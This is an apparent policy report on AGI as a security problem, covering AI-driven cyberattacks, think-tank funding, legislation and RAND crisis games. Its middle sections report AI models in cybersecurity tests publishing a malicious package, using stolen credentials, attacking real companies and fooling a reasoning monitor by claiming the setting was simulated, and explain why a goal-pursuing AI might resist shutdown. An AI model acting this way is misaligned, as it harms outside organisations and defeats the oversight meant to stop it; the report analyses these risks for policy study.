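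The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The bureau uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because an executive order requires it to, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had said that it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. The agency gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

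It is less clear that the wave shows nonexperts gaining new powers. Some of the best-documented users of ARTEX are experienced. Microsoft linked it to a group aligned with the Chinese state, and CrowdStrike, a security company, linked it to another China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine, according to The Hacker News. People still chose the targets. The public evidence that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper is therefore stronger than the evidence that it turns amateurs into skilled hackers, although the FBI's remark about minimal expertise supports the second claim.

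Early figures also need some care. The FBI's November alert said that one of these operations had enabled access to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. Six days later, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) said the attackers had only tried to sign in to them.

The NCSC's reassurance about familiar weaknesses applies to the attacks it had seen, most of which probably used models much less capable than the best available. On 1 December the agency warned of a "significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the test contained no planted flaw. If cheap models reach that level, attackers who now depend on familiar weaknesses may be able to find new ones.

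### When an AI system counts as an actor

RAND's fourth problem is an AGI with enough autonomy and agency to count as an independent actor in world affairs. Governments already have to deal with non-state actors, such as drug cartels and large oil companies, because these have aims, resources and the ability to act without permission. To act similarly, an AI system would have to pursue an aim for weeks or longer, obtain computing power and perhaps money, and keep running when its owner wanted it shut down. It could seriously harm a country, for example by disabling its power grid, whether or not it was conscious.

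An AI system is misaligned if it acts in ways that conflict with the intentions of its designers or operators. Loss of control also requires that the operators can't reliably stop it. A misaligned system that people can switch off is a faulty and perhaps dangerous product. Software can also spread beyond control without having any real goal. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers, disrupted much of the early internet after spreading more aggressively than its author intended. RAND is worried about a system that has an aim its operators don't share and treats their efforts to stop it as obstacles.

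Most goals are harder to achieve once the system pursuing them stops running, so an AI system that planned well enough would have a reason to resist being turned off, even without a survival instinct. Developers can train models to accept shutdown, but they can't guarantee that the training will hold in every situation. Mitre counts loss of control among the contingencies that the government should plan for in advance, and RAND has built a crisis exercise, Robot Insurgency, around it.

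### Break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added a fourth incident that the search had missed. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's confirmation in August, and The Indian Express reported Google's in September.

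Anthropic's models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional company's computers to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found that the fictional company's employees were supposed to install a software package that didn't exist, so it set out to publish a malicious one under the same name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Registering required an email address, and the first way the model tried to get one required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that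 system to get into the company's database. Early on, the model had noted in its written reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In all four runs, it identified the company as real and continued the attack. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after identifying the target as real. Stopping was partly luck, since the model usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points.

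In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely than the original to identify a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

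In a simulated version of the episode, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors, which checks models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

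### Why the break-ins fall short of loss of control

The Anthropic models were misaligned, but nobody lost the ability to stop them. Each run involved a single copy, which worked for 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. The company saw no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other copies or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. Before breaking into outside systems, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort its task, which is nearly the opposite of resisting shutdown. This account comes mostly from Anthropic, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

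OpenAI's case comes closer to the scenario because its models broke out of a sealed test environment instead of leaving one that was already open. But to match the scenario, the models would also have had to keep themselves running against their operators' wishes.

It is less comforting that the models were only doing their assigned task, because RAND's scenario requires only that an AI pursue an ordinary goal without restraint. Mythos 5 worked around repeated obstacles to finish an exercise, and an operator trying to shut it down could be another obstacle. Nobody tried to interrupt it, so the episode can't show what it would have done if someone had.

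Operators also can't stop an incident they haven't noticed. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions. A government relying on developers to report such events could therefore learn of them months late, even if the developer was honest.

### What happens if a developer releases a defensive model?

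There are trade-offs among the five problems Mitre warned of. For example, a developer that trains a model to find and repair software flaws has to decide whether to let everyone download it or give it only to selected companies and agencies.

| Problem | If everyone can download it | If only selected defenders have it |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Defenders everywhere can fix the flaws that a first striker would need. | The few who hold it know of flaws that others don't, and could exploit them. |
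| Shifts in power | Rival states get it too. | Its holders keep a lead until others catch up. |
| Empowered nonexperts | Criminals can use it to find flaws to attack. | Criminals have to wait for a leak, a theft or an imitation. |
| Artificial entities | Stronger networks are harder for a stray AI to enter, but nobody can recall every copy of the model. | Its owner can shut it down, but many networks stay weak. |
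| Instability | Rivals have less reason to fear a secret advantage, but anonymous attacks become more common and a government may get the blame. | Rivals may suspect that the "defensive" model is a weapon. |

Open release therefore makes a splendid first strike harder but ordinary crime easier. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether defenders can repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The FBI knows of intrusions in which attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Many hospitals and town councils take weeks to install an update, and some old equipment never gets one. Open release would therefore probably help attackers more than defenders in the short run. Martin reports that the NCSC's David Chismon expects the same of AI generally, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

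A sensible compromise is to give the model first to the people who maintain widely used software and release it more widely after they have made repairs. But a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install it may be worse off for a while. People outside the selected group can also get access to the model early.

Still, a developer can later release a model it has held back, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. The developer of ARTEX, for example, withdrew the tool on 8 October after reports of abuse, but it kept spreading. According to The Hacker News, a search of web data from June to late November found 8,427 publicly visible ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

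### What the list leaves out

RAND's list has no separate entry for economic disruption or for the possibility that a small domestic group could use AGI to take power. Mitre and Predd do expect advanced AI to transform economies and societies as well as armed forces, and Chorev and Predd mention fears about job losses. Other security discussions have a similar focus to RAND's list. At a January 2026 meeting on AGI described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and a group of experts considered how to prepare for misuse, proliferation and loss of control.

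Leaving economic disruption out of a list for defence strategists seems reasonable, because most of the remedies belong to other departments. The Pentagon doesn't run unemployment insurance or set taxes. But mass unemployment could shrink the tax revenue that pays for the armed forces or turn voters against alliances, and a strategy should allow for that.

Concentration of power is harder for defence planners to leave to someone else, because the Pentagon will help decide which military jobs go to AI systems, who can give those systems orders and whether they will refuse illegal ones. People who seize power illegally need the obedience of soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems doing the same jobs might obey whoever controlled them.

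It also bears on the other five problems, because some of their remedies would concentrate power. Keeping the strongest models secret may slow criminals and rival states, but it leaves fewer people able to notice abuse. In RAND's New '90s scenario, direct government control of AGI counts as a gain for the United States. Whether most Americans would gain depends on who in the government holds that control and who can overrule them.

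A strategy could deal with much of the danger without naming a particular person as the threat, for instance by requiring that no single official or company executive be able to change a military AI system's instructions without the consent of others. That would make it less awkward to ask the Pentagon to plan against its own commander in chief, an objection RAND might raise.

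## The think tanks that study AGI as a security problem

RAND began studying AGI on its own initiative and pays for the work out of gifts and its own income, although governments, universities and other nonprofits sponsor most of its research. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, philanthropy lets it take on questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients.

Much of the planning for AGI began this way, with donors paying for research that officials hadn't yet requested. Congress has sometimes commissioned such work itself. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The executive director's letter in the commission's *Final Report* describes how government agencies lent it civilian and military staff, and how members of Congress and their aides worked closely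 with it. Unlike a donor-funded think tank, such a commission has an audience from the start.

### RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI

Mitre and Predd launched the initiative in December 2023 to study how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. They accepted that the timing was uncertain, but wrote that the United States risked being "intellectually bankrupt" if it assumed AGI wouldn't come and it did. The initiative was originally part of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. It is now a separate centre, directed by Predd, in the Global and Emerging Risks division that Mitre heads.

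RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI lists its focus areas as framing the challenge, strategy, planning and preparedness, and games. Framing mostly means moving past arguments about definitions to practical consequences. The centre brings technologists together with strategists, economists and political scientists, and it has run hundreds of crisis simulations for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners. Predd and colleagues explain that games are useful when nobody yet knows which parts of a problem matter most. Games also get busy officials to spend two hours thinking about AGI, which a long paper may not do.

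The same report names eight philanthropic supporters: Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn, Founders Pledge, Longview, Ergo Impact, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse and DALHAP Investments. Several are known for their concern about AI catastrophe. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy, which advised them on their giving, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was an early investor in Anthropic. RAND's published donor list for the whole division is longer and includes donors with much broader interests, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts.

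It is harder to tell how much of this money went to work on AGI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Its listed uses include a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million for similar purposes. Matheny put a separate Open Philanthropy gift of $6 million into the Technology and Security Policy Center, which housed the AGI initiative along with other work. The $10.5 million gift came two months before the AGI initiative began, but the timing is weak evidence that the gift paid for the initiative.

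### How the other programmes differ

When the congressional commission finished, its staff wanted to continue the work. According to AI Today (2025), Henry Kissinger suggested a model: the Special Studies Project, which he had led for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in the 1950s and which influenced several presidents. The result was the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). In January 2025, SCSP published *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president about how to beat China to AGI.

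The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a younger group, began publishing in September 2023. Its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* describes work on preparedness, supply chains and international coordination, and a programme to train policy researchers.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are established defence and foreign policy institutes, and AGI is a small part of their work. CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center focuses on how the Pentagon and intelligence agencies can adopt AI responsibly. Perry World House's main contribution on AGI is the collection of papers it commissioned with RAND.

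| Programme | What it assumes about timing | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| SCSP | In January 2025 it expected "the next level of AGI" that year. | The president and White House staff |
| IAPS | AI is accelerating towards AGI. | Congress, the executive branch and industry |
| Perry World House | Each author decides. Brundage forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. | Policymakers and scholars of international security |
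| RAND | AGI is a credible possibility with no known date. | Mainly US officials, but also companies and allies |
| CNAS | Its 2026 report supposes that AGI is imminent or already here, without judging whether that is so. | US and allied policymakers |
| CSIS | Its centre works mostly on AI that already exists, so little depends on the date. | Defence and intelligence officials |

SCSP's forecast was less bold than it sounds, because its memo divides AGI into levels and the chatbots of 2023 already counted as the lowest. Brundage's forecast is bolder, and with 2027 weeks away, the best models still fail at a good deal of ordinary office work.

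CNAS avoids the problem by supposing that AGI exists and asking what would follow. This is a sensible way to study consequences, but an official deciding how much to spend on AGI compared with, say, drones or shipyards also needs some estimate of how likely AGI is, which most of these programmes decline to give.

### How the work reaches officials

Testimony is the most visible route. On 25 March 2025 Mitre appeared before the Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity alongside executives from Scale AI and Cohere, two companies that sell AI to governments. The transcript, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), lists only two senators as present, the chairman, Mike Rounds, and Jacky Rosen. Rounds asked how the country could keep developing AI quickly without ignoring the dangers. Mitre answered that the government should understand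 the technology, experiment with military uses, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. When Rosen asked about guardrails, he recommended testing what models can do but left regulation to the government.

Researchers also brief officials directly. In June 2025 Mitre gave a talk on the five problems for Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Pentagon programme that brings outside research to military commands. IAPS sent written comments when the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. After Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed advanced hacking abilities, IAPS called on the White House to write a national security strategy for frontier AI, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*.

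In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists held a private meeting on AGI in the US Capitol, with about 80 people from government, industry and research. Participants could repeat what they heard but not who had said it, which let officials speak more freely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for warning about AI catastrophe, helped pay for the meeting. The organisers then published policy options, including a government-wide hub for AI risk modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

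Ideas also spread when people move between government and think tanks. Mitre worked on strategy and scenarios at the Pentagon for over a decade before joining RAND, so he knows what a defence planner can use. Others move into government, including fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge there. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such fellows' salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others at the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the White House and think tanks including RAND. Many later received permanent government jobs.

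### Do donors worried about catastrophe set the agenda?

Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's initial funding of $2.9 million. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows across Washington, and Lazzaro (2023) summarised the charge as covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also funded several of the think tanks. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced IAPS's early funding to Open Philanthropy through another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities, and reported that CNAS had also received money from Open Philanthropy.

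Many of these donors and researchers have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has come to treat preventing AI catastrophe as a priority. Matsakis argued that the new groups belong to one ideological tradition and that lawmakers need to hear from people outside it. The most justified worry is that a senator might hear the same concern from a fellow in their office, a RAND witness and an IAPS memo, and mistake it for three independent opinions.

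Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funder. The Washington Examiner gives the example of Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill giving American customers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, so any role the fellow had is unconfirmed.

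Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen fellows for ideology and leaves their work to the host office. Open Philanthropy told Politico it had no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. RAND says its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

RAND's reply may well be true, but donors can shape a research agenda without influencing the findings. Funding a centre on AGI leads to more research on AGI, whatever the conclusions. Those conclusions vary. Fearon's paper for RAND and Perry World House argued that nuclear deterrence would probably survive AGI, and CNAS republished The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), which calls the term too arbitrary to guide policy.

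Concern about AGI has also spread well beyond these donors' circle. In May 2026, *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump, described new model releases as "national security events". *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), found that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. The sample is small, and IST has its own partnership with the Future of Life Institute. Donors probably explain why the planning started so early, but they explain less of why it has continued, since the cyberattacks and break-ins of 2026 gave officials their own reasons to plan.

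### Do defence institutes import an arms race?

Other critics worry that security institutes turn AGI into a contest with China and so encourage the race they claim to be managing. SCSP's memo, the clearest example, calls for several "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, and options for the president to destroy, disrupt or delay hostile AGI systems.

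This language also comes from outside think tanks. In a 2024 report quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. At the March 2025 hearing, Scale AI's witness called the race "neck and neck", and Rounds said that the United States couldn't slow down.

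SCSP would argue that the competition exists whatever anyone calls it. SCSP's memo cites two Chinese institutes that openly aim for AGI. CNAS, however, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Participants at the Capitol meeting also warned against describing the competition as a simple race, because China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. Many were sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI. RAND includes instability from racing among its five problems.

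The charge therefore fits SCSP much better than it fits RAND or CNAS. But donors who fear catastrophe and strategists who fear China agree on some policies, notably limits on chip exports to China. Proposals that both groups support meet little resistance in Washington, so officials should check that someone has made the case against them.

### From a paper to a law

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The record shows some of the steps that led there:

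1. In January 2025 SCSP's memo proposed a six-month steering committee on AGI, reporting to the president.
2. In February RAND published the five problems, and in March Mitre presented them to Rounds's subcommittee.
3. On 31 July Rounds introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), to create an AGI Steering Committee in the Pentagon.
4. On 18 December the annual defence authorisation act became law with the renamed committee in it.

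RAND's paper certainly fed into the hearing, because Mitre wrote that he had drawn his testimony from it. The link between the bill and the law is nearly as certain. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* gives the same deadlines as the bill, 1 April 2026 for the committee and 31 January 2027 for its report. DefenseScoop (2025) also quotes a list of technologies to study that closely matches the bill's, including neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain.

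Rounds's reasons for writing the bill can only be inferred. Four months earlier, Mitre had urged him in testimony to plan for AGI but hadn't proposed a committee. SCSP's memo proposed one and also recommended loans and loan guarantees, which the bill lists as possible ways to fund AGI adoption. But SCSP wanted a body that would quickly start several large programmes, while Rounds proposed one that would study the subject and report in 2027. Steering committees are common in the Pentagon, which already had an office for lending to technology companies. Rounds had also helped lead the Senate's AI forums in 2023 and could have arrived at the idea without either think tank. The bill credits neither, but SCSP seems the more likely source of the committee's form, and RAND may have strengthened the case for having one.

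A later proposal looks even more like think-tank work. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan drafted an amendment to create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The initiative would run tabletop exercises and write response plans, including plans for coordinating with AI developers and data-centre operators in a crisis. RAND had been recommending much the same, but the amendment doesn't cite a source for its ideas, and the Pentagon has long run war games of its own.

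## Crisis exercises: what officials did when AGI arrived in a game

Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon run tabletop exercises, in which people play officials responding to a scripted crisis. RAND had run 52 such games based on nine AGI scenarios by autumn 2025, according to Girven, who describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

RAND calls these exercises Day After games, after a 1983 television film about nuclear war. It used the method to study nuclear proliferation and then, in 1995, what people then called information warfare. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers ran one game, in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia, six times in five months and revised it as they went.

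### How the games work

A game about AGI takes two hours and has ten to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. In the national security versions they usually play the Principals Committee, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe the procedure:

1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, using invented intelligence reports and news. The players can ask questions.
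2. The players discuss what the crisis means for the country, consider options that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and agree on advice for the president.
3. The story moves forward, usually for the worse, and the players go through the same steps again.
4. The facilitator asks what they now think of their earlier advice. Some groups also "backcast", which means working out what someone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

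Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. Unless the script says otherwise, they assume that politics, technology and the weaknesses in the country's computer systems are much as they are today.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts later search the notes for three kinds of material. Key issues are the judgments the players' advice depended on. Capabilities are things the players wished the government had, such as a way to trace an attack quickly. Playbooks are written sequences of actions they wished someone had prepared.

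RAND's game takes two hours, compared with a full day for the Canadian workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios*. The shorter format lets RAND repeat the game with many different groups.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game about a race with China. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

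The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They had no way to check whether China's timetable was technically realistic, and the American company had an obvious motive to exaggerate. They wanted the government to be able to judge such claims for itself and to have a framework for dealing with AI companies as the technology became more powerful.

Players also debated what was holding the companies back. Many favoured more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

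Players disagreed most sharply about China. Those who thought falling behind was the greater danger wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The more a player believed in a first-mover advantage, the more seriously they considered steps that would help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

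Players' estimates of the time available to the government depended on what they meant by AGI. The company in the game pointed to a performance threshold, but players still disagreed about what reaching AGI meant. RAND could try a version of the game that describes what the model can do without using the term, as Mitre's question about a million programmers does. If players split in the same way, their disagreement is about China or safety, and a better definition wouldn't settle it.

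### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this game four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. It opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The government doesn't know who is responsible.

A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. Nobody controls them or knows their goals.

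In the first turn, all four groups discussed who was behind the attack and whether China was involved, because most of their response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a response forceful enough to keep China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, players needed China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

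A government can't easily do all of these at once. Even if the players were 70 percent sure that China was responsible, mobilising against it would carry a 30 percent chance of alienating the partner they needed most. Mobilising would have been a mistake in RAND's story only because RAND chose a rogue AI as the culprit, and the lesson would have been the opposite if it had chosen China.

Smith and colleagues don't say how many players leaned each way, or what each group finally advised the president to do. Their report is therefore good evidence that attribution can divide players, but it doesn't show which way a real committee would go.

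The problem also arises without AGI. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) describes more conventional cyberattack games, in which players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure a government was behind the attack. One player said they had to "hurry up and wait". In Robot Insurgency, players said uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. Both reactions make sense, and a real committee would probably feel both at once, which is a good reason to invest in tracing attacks quickly.

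### Measures that don't depend on the attacker

Since they couldn't be sure who was responsible, the players looked for "no regret" measures, which would be worth taking whoever the attacker was. They found these:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, including command, control and communications
- isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised
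- planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

Isolating data centres belongs on the list only with a qualification. It may be the right response whoever the attacker is, but it could also cut off hospital records or card payments, which the government would regret if the data centre turned out not to be compromised. The players knew that their emergency measures could do a lot of economic and social damage, and asked for estimates of how much. Improving defences and writing a plan are much safer.

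The players also didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down the riskiest ones and leave the rest running. With no better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Private companies, some of them foreign, build and run most of these machines. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since a compromised robot might ignore a command sent over the network. But two groups understandably worried about security and civil rights, because a switch that lets the government stop every car might let a hacker do it too.

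In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, but nobody was sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems they would need to organise a response. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing to be set up well before any crisis.

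Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted something like civil defence, in which citizens might destroy potentially dangerous machines. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. They never resolved this, but they agreed that the government should have its message ready.

### A pandemic, an economic crisis and a national champion

RAND has since reported on games about quite different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games with 119 participants, in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI was a "game changer" for biological weapons or just made existing dangers worse, and about whether to restrict AI models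 or focus on the people likely to misuse them.

Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is a more convincing no-regret measure than isolating data centres, because detecting an unusual virus early is useful whether it came from a terrorist attack, a laboratory accident or an animal.

Some of the games also cover economic disruption, which Mitre's five problems leave out. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could put people out of work faster than existing safety nets could handle. That fear is reasonable, but the scenarios were about AI causing profound economic disruption, so the players were partly repeating what they had been told.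 Economists would need data on claims and budgets to judge whether unemployment insurance would be overwhelmed.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards, so pressure on the first company was no longer enough.

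Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Players of Two Moonshots had the same difficulty with the American company's claim to have reached AGI. The finding gains some support from appearing in games with such different scripts, though RAND's researchers worked on both sets of games and used the same method.

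Members of Congress have played through a nearer-term crisis. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026 for members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In the scenario, China was in effect quarantining Taiwan, and its hackers were suspected of attacking the American ports, railways and airports that would carry troops and supplies. Defense One (2026) reported that the lawmakers had to choose which networks to defend first and decide whether moving US forces would deter China or make things worse. Reporters had to leave before the discussion so that the players could speak candidly.

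### Who was in the room

RAND's games are often described as showing what officials would do, but most of the people who played Robot Insurgency were not officials. Smith and colleagues give the numbers, which come to 50 players in all:

| Run | Current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
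| Total | 17 | 18 | 15 |

Some of the 17 officials were very experienced, including former deputy secretaries. Eleven of the 17 were in the fourth run. In the other three runs, 33 of the 39 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and most of those in the third run were junior. Smith and colleagues combine the results, so we can't tell whether the officials in the fourth run behaved differently from the analysts. The European sessions, which had 45 to 60 senior officials in total, are better evidence about how people in government react.

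RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or might be affected by AGI, then added people who had shown an interest in the subject or whom its own AI experts recommended. That is a sensible way to get an informed discussion, but it probably left out many officials who think AGI is a distraction, and a real Principals Committee might well include one.

Even apart from all this, the samples are small. Players in the same room influence one another, so there are effectively four observations rather than 50. If a share q of all possible groups would ask for a back channel to China, the chance that four independent groups would all ask for one is q⁴. When q is one half, that chance is about 6 percent, so four unanimous runs are just about compatible with half of all groups not asking for one. Ten unanimous runs would be much stronger evidence, since they would rule out values of q below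 about 74 percent at the usual 5 percent level. Both calculations overstate the evidence because they assume the groups are independent, when in fact they had the same script and were recruited in much the same way.

### What players can't tell anyone about AI

In Robot Insurgency, AI agents can spread through the world's infrastructure and take over factories because RAND wrote the story that way. Whether AI could do this is one of the main points of disagreement. Someone who thinks it is impossible could play the game in good faith, ask for the same emergency powers as the other players, and leave without changing their mind.

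Evidence on that question has to come from elsewhere. An earlier RAND study found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks. But by June 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) had found that AI agents made hacking much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. That summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. An AI-driven cyberattack is therefore more plausible than it was when RAND wrote the script, but nothing that has happened comes close to agents holding on to factories around the world while governments try to remove them.

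RAND set the scenario in late 2025 or early 2026, and no robot insurgency happened in that period. This doesn't count against the game, because RAND wasn't making a forecast, but it is a reason for caution when someone cites a game as a reason to expect a catastrophe.

The script may also be unfair to the defenders. The attacker has AI far better than today's, while players are told to assume that their own systems are about as vulnerable as today's. A country facing such agents would probably have some good ones of its own. Some players in every run seem to have noticed this, since they argued for rapidly developing AI for cyber defence.

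The players also don't find out whether their advice works. The second turn is the same whatever they decide in the first, and nobody plays China. All four groups wanted help from Beijing, but no player could refuse, demand something in return or suspect a trick. The games therefore can't show whether cooperating with China or mobilising against it would work.

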